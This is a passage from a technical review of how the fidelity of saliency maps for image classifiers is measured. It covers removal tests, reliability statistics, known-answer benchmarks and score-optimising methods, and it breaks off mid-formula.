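F-Fidelity did best or tied for best in all four rows. But R-Fidelity matched it in three of them, so removing fewer pixels at a time accounted for much of the improvement. Fine-tuning made a clear difference only for Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100.

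ROAR almost exactly reversed the correct order in that case, rating pure noise above the intact Grad-CAM maps. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the masks leaked the class or that the retrained networks had not converged. Leakage would lower the rating of an intact Grad-CAM map, because masking with it leaves a hole with a recognisable shape, while noise breaks the shape up.

Telling a map from a noisier copy of itself is easier than comparing two real methods. Adding noise also scatters the removed pixels, so the six versions differ in the damage they cause to the image as well as in fidelity. Tests on data built so that the correct answer is known avoid this problem.

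F-Fidelity can also estimate how many pixels are in the most important group. Suppose an image has 100 equally important pixels, a map ranks them first, and the test removes 50 pixels at random from the top of the ranking. All 50 are important if they come from the top 100, but only about 25 are if they come from the top 200, so removing them has less effect. Zheng and colleagues prove that, as the test draws from more of the top-ranked pixels, the score rises until their number reaches the size of the most important group, and eventually falls. The proof assumes that the maps are based on Shapley values and that the copy handles missing pixels reliably.

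### Whether the copy is still the same classifier

Fine-tuning starts from the original network's weights, so the copy should resemble the original more than a network trained from scratch does. But the extra training is meant to change how the network responds to missing pixels, and it may do so by changing which evidence the network uses.

The bicycle photograph from the section on interacting pixels shows how this could happen. Suppose the original classifier uses the front wheel and the saddle but ignores the rear wheel:

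$$f_{\text{original}} = 4a + s$$

As before, $a$ and $s$ stand for the front wheel and the saddle. During fine-tuning, random masks hide the front wheel in some photographs that still carry the label "bicycle". The copy can reduce its errors by learning to use the rear wheel, $b$, as a substitute:

$$f_{\text{copy}} = 4\min(a + b,\, 1) + s$$

Hiding the front wheel lowers the original's score by 4 but does not change the copy's score. A faithful map of the original ranks the front wheel first, which the test on the copy would count as a mistake.

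Comparing the two networks' scores on whole photographs would not reveal the change, because both give an intact bicycle a score of 5. Craven and Shavlik's measure of fidelity, the share of examples on which two models agree, could therefore be 100%. Comparing the networks on images with a few pixels missing would be more informative, but they could again disagree either because they use different evidence or because the holes disrupt the original network's scoring.

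*F-Fidelity* shows that its test can rank noisy maps correctly, which would be unlikely if the fine-tuned copy used entirely different pixels from the original classifier. The copy may still weigh some regions differently, so a small difference between two good maps could come from the fine-tuning.

### Changes too small to see

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, avoid holes altogether. They shift every colour value in the image by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, choosing the direction that most increases the network's error:

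$$x^* = x + \tfrac{1}{255}\,\text{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is. This shift is a standard adversarial attack called the fast gradient sign method. The new image looks the same to a person, but the network's confidence in the original class usually falls. The test then undoes the shift, starting with the pixels the map ranks highest, and gives the map a better score if confidence recovers faster.

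Nieradzik and colleagues compared this test with deletion and insertion for 14 saliency methods on all 15 combinations of three image collections and five networks. They added two control maps, one of random noise and one from an edge detector, and expected the noise to rank last and the edge detector second to last.

| Test | Noise last (of 15) | Edge detector second to last (of 15) | Average agreement between rankings |
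|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2 | 3 | 0.236 |
| Insertion from black | 11 | 4 | 0.353 |
| Insertion from blur | 12 | 12 | 0.432 |
| Tiny shifts | 15 | 15 | 0.466 |

The last column is Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, averaged over pairs of combinations. The new test has a small advantage over insertion from blur in that column, but the results for the control maps support the new test more clearly.

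Confidence also recovered more steadily, rising or staying level in 96.7% of steps. In the other three tests, it moved in the expected direction in about 65% to 67% of steps. Nieradzik and colleagues take this as a sign that the images remain close to the training data. But a steady curve can be wrong, because restoring evidence against a class should lower confidence, as the sky does in the boat example.

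The new test changed the ranking a lot. Plain gradients had the lowest score of all 14 methods on both versions of insertion, and when insertion started from a black image, they scored below the edge detector. In the new test with tiny shifts, they came second, behind SmoothGrad.

Much of this change follows from how the test works. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss at pixel $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the shift, then for small shifts

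$$L(x^*) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

Undoing the shift at pixel $i$ lowers the loss by about $\varepsilon|g_i|$, so restoring the pixels with the largest gradients first lowers the loss fastest. A map that ranks pixels by gradient size is therefore close to the best possible for this test, regardless of how the network responds when larger parts of the image change.

The test measures sensitivity to tiny changes, which differs from reliance on what is in the image. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the map that ranks pixel one first does better on this test, although pixel two contributes more to the output.

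It is also doubtful whether the shifted images count as ordinary. Their colours are almost unchanged, but the shifts follow a coordinated pattern designed to mislead the network, and on chest X-rays they changed its answer in 95.8% of cases. *EvalAttAI* objects to an earlier attack-based test, c-Eval, because an attack is designed for all the pixels at once, and applying it to only some of them breaks the pattern. But the steady recovery curves suggest a partly undone attack still has a predictable effect, at least when the shifts are this small.

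### Choosing between the remedies

The remedies differ in which network takes the test, and that network is not always the one the maps explain.

| Remedy | Network tested | Network the maps explain | Scores single maps? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | New networks | Original | No | Repeated training for every method and removal level |
| ROAD | Original | Original | Yes, using confidence | Little more than ordinary removal |
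| Training with random masks | New network | Same new network | Yes | One training run and some accuracy |
| F-Fidelity | Fine-tuned copy | Original | Yes, by averaging random removals | One fine-tuning run per network |
| Tiny shifts | Original | Original | Yes, if the attack lowers confidence | One gradient and an ordinary test |

SmoothGrad's results depend heavily on the test. It did no better than random pixels in ROAR but came first in the test with tiny shifts. Some of the difference may come from how each study treated the signs of the scores. The tests also measure different things. ROAR measures how well a new network can classify images without the marked pixels, while the test with tiny shifts measures how much the original network's output changes when those pixels change slightly.

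ROAD can test maps of a network already in use without changing the model or favoring gradient-based maps, but it requires a control map whose top pixels are as clustered as those of the maps being tested. Fine-tuning is worth considering only if the network handles missing pixels poorly. Zheng and colleagues suggest checking this first by masking random parts of the images and measuring accuracy at several levels of masking. If accuracy barely falls, as they found for many language models, ordinary removal is good enough.

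## Whether the measures are reliable and correct

SmoothGrad's results in ROAR and the test with tiny shifts may differ only because the tests measure different things, or because one of them measures fidelity badly. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to, in this case fidelity. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too much is reliable but not valid. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a measure cannot be valid without being reliable. Reliability is also easier to check, because researchers can test it without knowing what the correct map looks like.

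### A reliability test on 10,000 small photographs

Tomsett and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs. The network classified 86% of the test images correctly. For each of the 10,000 test images, they made maps with four methods: sensitivity analysis, gradient × input, deep Taylor decomposition (a form of relevance propagation) and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values). They also made a control map with an edge detector.

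They scored the maps with AOPC in both removal orders and with the single-pixel faithfulness correlation. For AOPC they removed up to 100 pixels, about a tenth of the image. For the correlation they chose 100 pixels at random and removed each one on its own. They ran every test twice, replacing the removed pixels once with the mean colour and once with random colours.

When the most relevant pixels were removed first (MoRF), gradient × input had the best average score with the mean colour as the replacement, and DeepSHAP had the best with random colours. Removing the least relevant pixels first (LeRF) gave the same ranking with either replacement, but this ranking was largely the reverse of the MoRF one. Under LeRF, the edge detector, which does not use the network, scored best, followed by deep Taylor decomposition, and gradient × input came last.

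The single-pixel correlation averaged close to zero for every method. One likely reason is that the network's confidence was already above 0.99 on 59% of the images, and removing one pixel out of 1,024 would hardly change it.

### How consistently a measure ranks the methods

An average over 10,000 images can hide a lot of variation. To see how much, Tomsett and colleagues borrowed a statistic from psychological testing, where several raters assess the same people. They treated each image as a rater that ranks the saliency methods, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

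$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image produces the same ranking, and an alpha of 0 means the rankings agree no more than random ones would.

Suppose three images rank four methods as follows:

| | Method A | Method B | Method C | Method D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
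| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Image 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The disagreement between two ranks is here their squared difference. Each method gets the same rank from two images and a neighbouring rank from the third, so its three pairs of ranks have squared differences of 0, 1 and 1. Their average, $D_o$, is 0.67. The average squared difference over all 66 pairs of the twelve ranks, $D_e$, is 2.73. Alpha is therefore $1 - 0.67/2.73 \approx 0.76$. With thousands of images and no ties, alpha calculated this way is almost exactly the average rank correlation between two images' rankings.

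The table shows the alphas that Tomsett and colleagues found, after 100 removals in the case of AOPC.

| Measure | Mean colour, with edge detector | Mean colour, without | Random colours, with edge detector | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, MoRF | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, LeRF | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

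Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value here is 0.48, partly because the edge detector ranked low fairly consistently under MoRF. Among the real saliency methods alone, the highest is 0.37.

These low values may not be entirely due to errors in the measures. Alpha treats the images like examiners marking the same essay, whose differences are errors, but the most faithful method could actually differ from one image to another. If gradient × input really were more faithful on half the images and DeepSHAP on the other half, a perfect measure would have an alpha of about 0 for these two methods. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with raters is imperfect. Whatever the cause of the low values, the average ranking of methods is a poor guide to which method's map to trust on a new image.

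A low alpha matters less when the aim is to compare averages. The Spearman–Brown formula, also from psychological testing, estimates the reliability of a ranking averaged over $k$ images:

$$r_k = \frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}$$

With an alpha of 0.37 and 100 images, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.98 for the average ranking. Another 100 images from the same collection would probably produce nearly the same average ranking, although both rankings could be wrong.

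### Why the two removal orders disagreed

Tomsett and colleagues offer two explanations for the reversal between MoRF and LeRF. One is that maps resembling drawings of edges do well in LeRF but badly in MoRF. These maps give little relevance to large areas of even colour, so LeRF removes those areas first, and painting them the mean colour removes little that distinguishes one class from another. In MoRF, painting all the pixels along an edge the mean colour changes the contrast but leaves the edge visible. Random colours destroy more of the edge, and with them both the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored better in MoRF.

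The other explanation concerns negative relevance, which gradient × input and DeepSHAP produce. LeRF removes the most negative pixels first, so confidence should rise as evidence against the class disappears. Both methods did worse than a random order on the full set of images, but better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was at most 0.8. A ceiling effect would explain this, since a confidence of 0.99 can hardly rise, while damage to the image can still lower it.

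Tomsett and colleagues also tested whether the measures rank images similarly by how well a method explains them. For each method, they calculated the rank correlation between two measures' scores across the images.

| Measures compared | Sensitivity analysis | Gradient × input | DeepSHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation and MoRF | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
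| Single-pixel correlation and LeRF | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| MoRF and LeRF | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| MoRF with random colours and with mean colour | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

They conclude that the measures do not all capture the same quantity. A faithful map has a high AOPC in MoRF but a low one in LeRF, so if the table uses plain AOPC values, a positive correlation between the two orders indicates disagreement. The 0.77 for DeepSHAP would then mean that the images where it scores best in MoRF tend to be the ones where it scores worst in LeRF, and the small negative values in the second row would indicate weak agreement. The classifier probably loses confidence quickly on some photographs whatever the experimenter removes, which would raise AOPC in both orders. Subtracting one curve from the other, as the symmetric relevance gain does, cancels much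 of this effect.

The study used one network and one set of images. Tomsett and colleagues present it as showing that measures can be unreliable, not that they always are, and advise researchers to run the same checks on their own models. They also found that scores depended on the class of the image. Maps for frog images generally scored better than other maps on MoRF and worse on LeRF.

### Agreement between measures on larger networks

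In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared 14 measures, six of which are meant to assess fidelity. They applied the measures to nine saliency methods and three control maps: random noise, an edge detector, and a smooth blob in the centre of the image. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with another ResNet-50.

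For each pair of measures, they compared the two rankings of the 12 maps with Kendall's τ. Without ties, this is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

No pair of fidelity measures agreed significantly in all three settings. The single-pixel correlation and its version for sets of pixels agreed fairly well on ImageNet (τ = 0.82 for the ResNet-50 and 0.73 for the VGG-16), but their agreement on CIFAR-10 was not significant. In contrast, two measures of how concentrated a map is agreed closely in every setting, with a τ of 0.94 or more.

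Each ranking has only 12 maps, and Stassin and colleagues corrected for testing 15 pairs of measures, so the strongest correlation has to reach about 0.65 to count as significant. Their tests would have missed moderate agreement, so a non-significant correlation does not mean that two measures are unrelated.

They also repeated the fidelity tests on the ResNet-50 with black, white and two kinds of random replacement value. Selectivity, which here removed square patches, ranked the maps similarly whichever replacement value was used, with a τ of at least 0.85 between any two. Pixel flipping ranked them less consistently, with some τ values below 0.2.

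None of the six measures always placed all three control maps near the bottom. Random noise did well in pixel flipping and selectivity on the ResNet-50s, as it did in the deletion test by Danese and colleagues. The central blob came first or last in another measure, depending on the images. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so the blob often marks something the network uses, and a good rank for it is not necessarily a mistake.

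When results vary this much, researchers can choose a test that suits their own method, as Wickstrøm and colleagues demonstrated on chest X-rays. Researchers can also do this without intending to mislead, by trying several settings and keeping the one that seems to work. If two methods are equally good and five independent tests each favour one of them by chance, the probability that a given method wins at least one test is $1 - (1/2)^5 \approx 0.97$. Real settings are not independent, so the true probability is lower, but a single favourable result is still weak evidence unless the researchers chose the settings beforehand.

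### Questions about a single object

Even perfect agreement between measures would not prove them valid, because they could all share the same fault. Testing validity requires a case where the correct map is known in advance.

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, a network receives a computer-generated picture of three to ten solid shapes on a grey surface, together with a question such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. A faithful map should put most of its relevance on that sphere. If $O$ is the set of pixels the object covers, the score is the object's share of the map's total relevance:

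$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in O} R_i}{\sum_i R_i}$$

The table shows some of the average results for 39,761 questions about single objects, counting only those the network answered correctly. Each picture has 16,384 pixels.

| Method | All objects | Objects over 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 |
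| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Plain gradients | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients and much better than Grad-CAM, whereas the randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues had suggested the opposite. Its lead over plain gradients disappeared for large objects, so the ranking depends partly on object size.

These scores also show each method at its best, because the experimenters chose each method's settings using the same test. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the amount of noise its inventors recommend. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 when it started from the average colour, but only 0.27 when it started from a black image. Someone with a real network has no known correct answers to guide these choices. Relevance propagation also had many variants to choose from, and Samek, one of the three authors,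 helped invent it.

The test assumes that the network uses the object the question asks about. The network answered 98.2% of these questions correctly, and for questions about colour, the answer appears only on that object. On colour questions alone, relevance propagation scored 0.87 and most of the other methods' scores changed little. But a network may also need to process the other objects to rule them out, and it could identify an object's shape partly from its shadow, which the answer key counts as background. Some relevance outside the object may therefore be correct. The score also doesn't depend on where relevance falls within the object, so a map with all its relevance on one arbitrary pixel there would get a perfect 1.

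### Making sure that a network uses the planted evidence

High accuracy does not prove that a network uses everything its designers intended. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A faithful map of this network would leave the centre blank, and would therefore score lower on a test that treats the central objects as relevant.

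*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) tries to avoid this problem by making a weaker assumption. It describes two networks trained on images of objects pasted into scenes, one to name the object and the other to name the scene. It assumes only that the object matters more to the object network than to the scene network. The object network was 91.1% accurate on the combined images but only 9.7% accurate on scenes without objects, so it needed the objects.

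Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, criticize a test variant in which the pasted object also helps predict the scene, because a network could still rely on the scene alone. They found a similar flaw in an earlier data set of dogs and birds, where the background always matched the animal. A network trained on it could classify images accurately from either the animal or the background alone, so nobody could say in advance which one a faithful map should mark.

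Their solution is to make all the original evidence useless:

1. Take photographs of two bird species that look alike.
2. Give each photograph a new label, positive or negative, by the toss of a coin.
3. Add an artefact, such as a watermark or a blurred area, to every positive photograph.
4. Train a network to predict the new labels.

The bird no longer predicts the label, so a network that did not use the artefact would be right only half the time on new images. With 200 test images, the probability that such a network would reach 95% accuracy is less than one in $10^{43}$. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, with five kinds of artefact, and kept the 70% that reached 95% accuracy.

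One test measured the share of each map's relevance, ignoring signs, that fell in the region where an artefact could appear. This share should have been close to 100%, but none of the five saliency methods achieved that consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image, where a uniform map would have scored 40%.

The networks also used the absence of an artefact as evidence. If the positive photographs have a watermark in one corner, an empty corner shows that a photograph is negative. A faithful map should therefore mark the empty corner, and Zhou and colleagues count such a mark as correct. The maps were often better at marking a watermark than at marking an empty corner that the network had used.

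A score somewhat below 100% could still be correct, because the bird may slightly affect the network's confidence even if the network can't get the right answer without the artefact. But a network must have relied more on the artefact as it became more accurate during training, and the bird's minor influence does not explain why the share of relevance on the artefact hardly rose for most combinations of method and artefact.

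In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept each original label with probability $r$, so that the bird retained some predictive value. A nearly perfect network can then use both kinds of evidence. If Shapley values divide the credit for its accuracy, the artefact should get a share of at least

$$1.5 - r$$

or 70% when $r$ is 0.8. Many of the maps gave it less. They advise developers to do a dry run before relying on maps of a real network, by training a network that has to use a known artefact and checking whether the maps find it.

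### Removing parts of a bird without leaving a hole

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, measure which evidence a network uses, rather than assuming it, by removing body parts from computer-generated birds. The 50 invented species differ in their beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To remove a beak, a program redraws the same bird without one, which leaves no grey patch or blur. The training images also include birds with missing parts, each labelled with every species that the remaining parts could belong to, so the birds with parts removed are similar to images the network was trained on.

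For each test image, Hesse and colleagues removed the five parts one at a time and compared the drop in the class score with the relevance that the map gave to each part:

$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\bar{\rho}}{2}$$

Here $\bar{\rho}$ is the average rank correlation, so an uninformative map scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Across 24 combinations of explanation method and network, the methods often found the important areas, but none reliably showed how important each one was. The ranking of the methods also changed between networks, with RISE and gradient × input among those that swapped places.

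This removes most of the damage that affects ordinary removal tests, but interacting evidence is still a problem. A network may recognise a species from any of two or three parts, so losing one may have little effect, just as losing one wheel has little effect on the bicycle classifier that needs only one of the two. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their answer key treats the parts as independent. They say that the low scores may mean that the methods are poor or that a single number per part is too simple a description of the network. The best overall result came from BagNet, which processes small image patches more independently than most networks do. That is consistent with the second explanation, although the overall result also included scores other than SD.

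### Checking the measures on a hand-built network

Zhang and colleagues go further by building the network itself. They set its weights by hand so that it counts pixels of certain colours. Each image contains several coloured patches on a dark background, and the correct answer is the colour with the most pixels. A pixel passes the detector for a colour with red, green and blue values $(R, G, B)$ if

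$$C(r,g,b) = \max\bigl(0,\; I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\bigr) = 1$$

where each $I$ is 1 if the value matches exactly and 0 if it does not. Three matches give 1, and two or fewer give 0. The score for a colour is the number of pixels that pass. Every pixel in the patches therefore affects the answer, and all pixels of the same colour have the same influence.

Because the correct map for this network is known for certain, researchers can use the network to test the measures as well as the maps. Zhang and colleagues ranked the saliency methods by how well their positive relevance matched the correct map, then ranked them again by each of three measures that do not use that map. They did this for a network that ignores unfamiliar colours and for one that responds to them unpredictably, as a trained network might respond to images unlike those it was trained on. The table shows the rank correlation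 between each measure's ranking and the ranking based on the correct map.

| Measure | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network responds unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

When unfamiliar colours disturbed the network, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the correct one. This supports Picard and colleagues' suspicion that consistent insertion rankings can be misleading.

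Insertion and deletion were imperfect even without that disturbance. This may be partly because the answer key depends on the size of the relevance scores, while insertion and deletion use only their order. Sensitivity-n, which also uses the size of the scores, came closest to the key. Softmax may also contribute. With two colours, a lead of five pixels already gives a confidence of 0.993, so after a few correct pixels insertion barely distinguishes one good map from another. Zhang and colleagues did find that several methods' insertion curves overlapped on this network.

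### Whether the results apply to photographs

Known-answer tests are artificial, so a result on coloured patches may not hold for photographs. In early experiments, Tomsett and colleagues used generated images to obtain correct maps. This worked only with very simple models, and the results did not predict what they later found with more complex models and data.

This objection applies most strongly to the hand-built network, which recognises a red value of exactly 255 but not 254. Networks trained on photographs respond much more gradually to colour. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so it may be less informative about a detector that switches off when the red value drops by one. A method could therefore fail on this network and still work well on a trained one.

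Zhang and colleagues treat their test as a way to refute general claims. If a saliency method is claimed to work for any network of a certain kind, one failure disproves the claim, but passing the test does not prove it. The same reasoning applies to measures. The insertion result shows that an insertion ranking can be almost unrelated to the truth, but it does not show how often this happens with photographs.

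The other tests are closer to ordinary use. Zhou and colleagues used real bird photographs and a standard network, although a watermark is simpler than most natural evidence. Hesse and colleagues added real backgrounds and textured body parts to their bird images and found that their results changed little, because the networks learned to ignore the additions. They also recommend testing on natural images, since their birds lack some of the difficulties of real photographs.

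Rankings of methods do not carry over well even from one known-answer test to another. Grad-CAM came last in the CLEVR-XAI test, which compares maps with the exact outline of an object, but passed in *AttributionLab*, where Zhang and colleagues blurred the answer key to allow for Grad-CAM's coarse maps. Specific weaknesses seem to carry over better. Integrated gradients depended heavily on its starting image in both tests. On *AttributionLab*'s hand-built network, it failed when it started from black and passed when it started from the true background colour, a dark grey only slightly lighter.

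For a real network, the most informative known-answer test probably uses the same kind of photographs and the same network design as the intended use, with an artefact that could plausibly occur there. A method that misses the artefact in such a test is a poor choice for finding unknown artefacts.

### What a report of a fidelity score should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use saliency maps and similar explanations. It covers the model and the output to be explained, what counts as a feature, the replacement values, the random seeds, and any known failure modes that apply. It also asks for at least one randomisation test, one measure of fidelity and one measure of stability. One worked example reports an insertion score of 0.74 for integrated gradients on ImageNet. The checklist does not require the score of a control map, which readers need to judge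 whether 0.74 is good, or the spread of scores across images, which they need to judge how well 0.74 describes a single map.

A careful report of a fidelity score could add these details in a few lines. The entries below are invented.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim under test | The top-ranked regions are necessary for the network's answer |
| Network, images and output | ResNet-50, 1,000 chest X-rays, score before softmax |
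| Treatment of the map | Signs kept, relevance averaged over 16 × 16 patches |
| Removal procedure | Most relevant first, one patch at a time, until the image is empty |
| Replacement values | Mean colour, blur and interpolation, reported separately |
| Control maps | Random patches, a random rectangle of equal area and an edge detector |
| Spread | Average, standard deviation and share of images on which the map beat each control |
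| Consistency | Krippendorff's alpha for the ranking of methods across images |
| Second measure | The same test in the LeRF order, including any disagreement |
| Known-answer test | Share of relevance on a planted marker, with proof that the network needs the marker |
| Choice of settings | Fixed on a separate set of images before the comparison |

The share of images on which a map beats its controls is especially useful to someone who has to act on individual maps. Fixing the settings in advance is also important when researchers test their own method. If they try several settings, publishing all the results lets readers see whether the method's advantage depends on one of them.

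## High scores reached through a different internal computation

Besides choosing favourable settings, researchers can raise a fidelity score by having a program search for the map that scores best. The search should find the most faithful map if insertion and deletion measure fidelity, but if they measure something slightly different, it may find a map that scores well because of that difference.

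### The case for optimising the score

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why anyone would design a saliency method on other principles when a program could search for the best score directly. They tested such a program on a neural network that classifies film-review sentences as positive or negative. The program ranks the words one position at a time, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. It favours words that lower the network's output most when removed and preserve it best when shown alone. Its rankings reached an AOPC of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, the best existing method they tested, and 0.218 for a random order.

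The main reason for doubt is Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise it. Zhou and Shah checked for this by scoring their rankings with four other measures, adding noise to the rankings, and planting words that determined the label. They found at most slight overfitting. The planted words are the most convincing check, because the search cannot optimise for an answer it does not have. With a single planted word, the search always found it, as did LIME. With whole planted sentences, the search ranked first of six methods in one design and fourth in another.

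These results may not carry over to photographs. The sentences had 19 words on average, and the program could only keep or delete whole words. A photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, and many image methods can also partly fade each one, so a search has far more ways to find patterns that happen to raise the score.

A map can also get the best possible score on a measure and still miss features the classifier uses. Zhou and Shah prove that removing each feature on its own and recording the drop gives the best possible single-feature correlation. For the bicycle classifier that needs only one wheel, this method produces the map that leaves both wheels blank, because removing either wheel alone causes no drop.

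### Training a network to rank pixels

Møller and colleagues apply the idea to images with a method called Ra-NEM. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the masking network, to produce its maps. The insertion score is the average confidence over every possible number of visible pixels, so confidence at a randomly chosen number $k$ is an unbiased estimate of it. Each training step therefore minimises

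$$\ell = -\,p_c\bigl(x_{\text{top-}k(a+g)}\bigr)$$

where $a$ is the map, $g$ is random noise, and $p_c$ is the classifier's confidence when only the $k$ highest-scoring pixels are visible. The noise makes pixels with similar scores swap places between steps, so training can compare different selections. A hard cut-off at rank $k$ gives no useful gradient, so the program substitutes a smooth curve when it calculates one. A constant colour, blur or random noise, chosen at random, replaces the hidden pixels.

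Møller and colleagues scored nine methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. The table shows three of the methods.

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT | VGG16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.506 | 0.395 | 0.494 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.336 | 0.532 | 0.422 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.456 | 0.313 | 0.374 |

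Ra-NEM came first on three networks but only fifth on VGG16. Its masking network uses what it learned in training to predict a good map for each photograph, rather than searching for the best one, so it can fail to find the best map.

Ra-NEM also did well on other measures. On average, removing 16.8% of the image in the order Ra-NEM ranked it was enough to change ResNet50's classification, compared with 24.2% for RISE. But this is another removal test, and it fills the removed areas with a value that Ra-NEM used in training. Ra-NEM's maps also changed the least when noise was added to the photographs, which shows that they are stable but not that they are faithful.

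In the randomisation test, the maps of the trained and randomised classifiers had an average rank correlation of 0.051. This result cannot establish Møller and colleagues' conclusion that the masking network reflects how the classifier works and has not simply learned to outline objects. The masking network takes the classifier's internal features as input, so randomising the classifier would also scramble the maps of a masking network that only outlined objects.

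Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train a network on deletion and insertion together. Their method, AHA, represents a ranking as a grid of numbers $P_{ji}$, which give the share of image region $i$ that occupies position $j$. An ordinary ranking uses only zeros and ones. AHA allows fractions, so a region can be 70% in first place and 30% in second, and a small change in a score changes the ranking smoothly. The mask for the top $k$ positions is

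$$m_i^{(k)} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ji}$$

Schinagl and colleagues recognised that ranking single pixels could exploit the classifier's weaknesses. So during training they ranked squares about 8 to 32 pixels across, varied the size and position of the grid, and penalised isolated peaks.

AHA was tested on a vision transformer with 5,000 photographs, using two measures it had not optimised. On ROAD, its gap between the LeRF and MoRF results was the largest, at 0.555, compared with 0.498 for MDA, a method that optimises a map separately for each photograph. On MAS, which also depends on the size of the relevance scores, AHA scored 0.471 and MDA 0.497. AHA's maps matched object outlines almost as well as MDA's, but that is evidence of plausibility rather than fidelity.

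The ROAD and MAS results make it less likely that AHA succeeds only with one replacement value or scoring formula. But both metrics score a map by the classifier's output, so they cannot detect a change in how the classifier computes that output. Schinagl and colleagues themselves describe deletion and insertion as proxies for explanation quality.

They also ran a known-answer test. They added a white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and trained the classifier further, until it recognised all sunglasses images that had the circle. AHA's network did not mark the circle at first, because it was trained on the original classifier and receives only the photograph and the class. After a few optimisation steps using the altered classifier, the example maps shifted to the circle. Without these steps, AHA's maps reflect the classifier as it was during AHA's training.

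### Output fidelity and internal fidelity

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, distinguish two kinds of fidelity that a fidelity score can conflate. A map has output fidelity if the marked pixels control the classifier's output when a test removes or restores them. It has internal fidelity if they do so through the same computation the classifier used on the intact photograph. Zhang and McMillan call it "pathway rerouting" when a masked image gets the same answer through a different computation.

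Suppose a classifier computes the score for "bicycle" as

$$f = 4w + 4t$$

where $w$ is an internal wheel detector and $t$ is a detector for fine stripes. In the intact photograph, $w = 1$ and $t = 0$, so the score is 4. A map that restores the photograph in thin strips on a grey background might hide the wheel's shape and create stripes, so that $w = 0$ and $t = 1$. The score is again 4, and the insertion test gives the map full credit. But the strips do not explain why the classifier recognised a bicycle in the photograph.

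Damage to an image in ordinary removal tests mostly lowers confidence, but here a search selects damage that raises confidence in the requested class.

Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that a masked image can reach a high score through a different internal computation. They took a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, and searched for parts that VGG16 would classify as "limousine" with the rest masked. The search succeeded, but it failed once they prevented the masked image from activating internal features that the original photograph had not activated.

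A similar problem affects images made to show what a network's internal units respond to. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) compares how Inception-V1 processes such images and natural photographs of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for the two kinds of image were about as dissimilar as those for photographs from unrelated classes. An image can therefore produce a strong final response without the network processing it as it would a photograph.

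### Nested masks optimised for insertion

To find out what insertion rewards, Zhang and McMillan optimise it without any restriction on the classifier's internal activations. For each photograph, their program works as follows:

1. Find a mask that keeps about 10% of the image and gives the requested class the highest possible score.
2. Enlarge it to keep about 30%, then 50%, 70% and 90%, without fading anything that an earlier mask kept.
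3. Average the five masks to get one map.

If $q$ is the share of the image to be replaced, each mask $\alpha_q$ minimises

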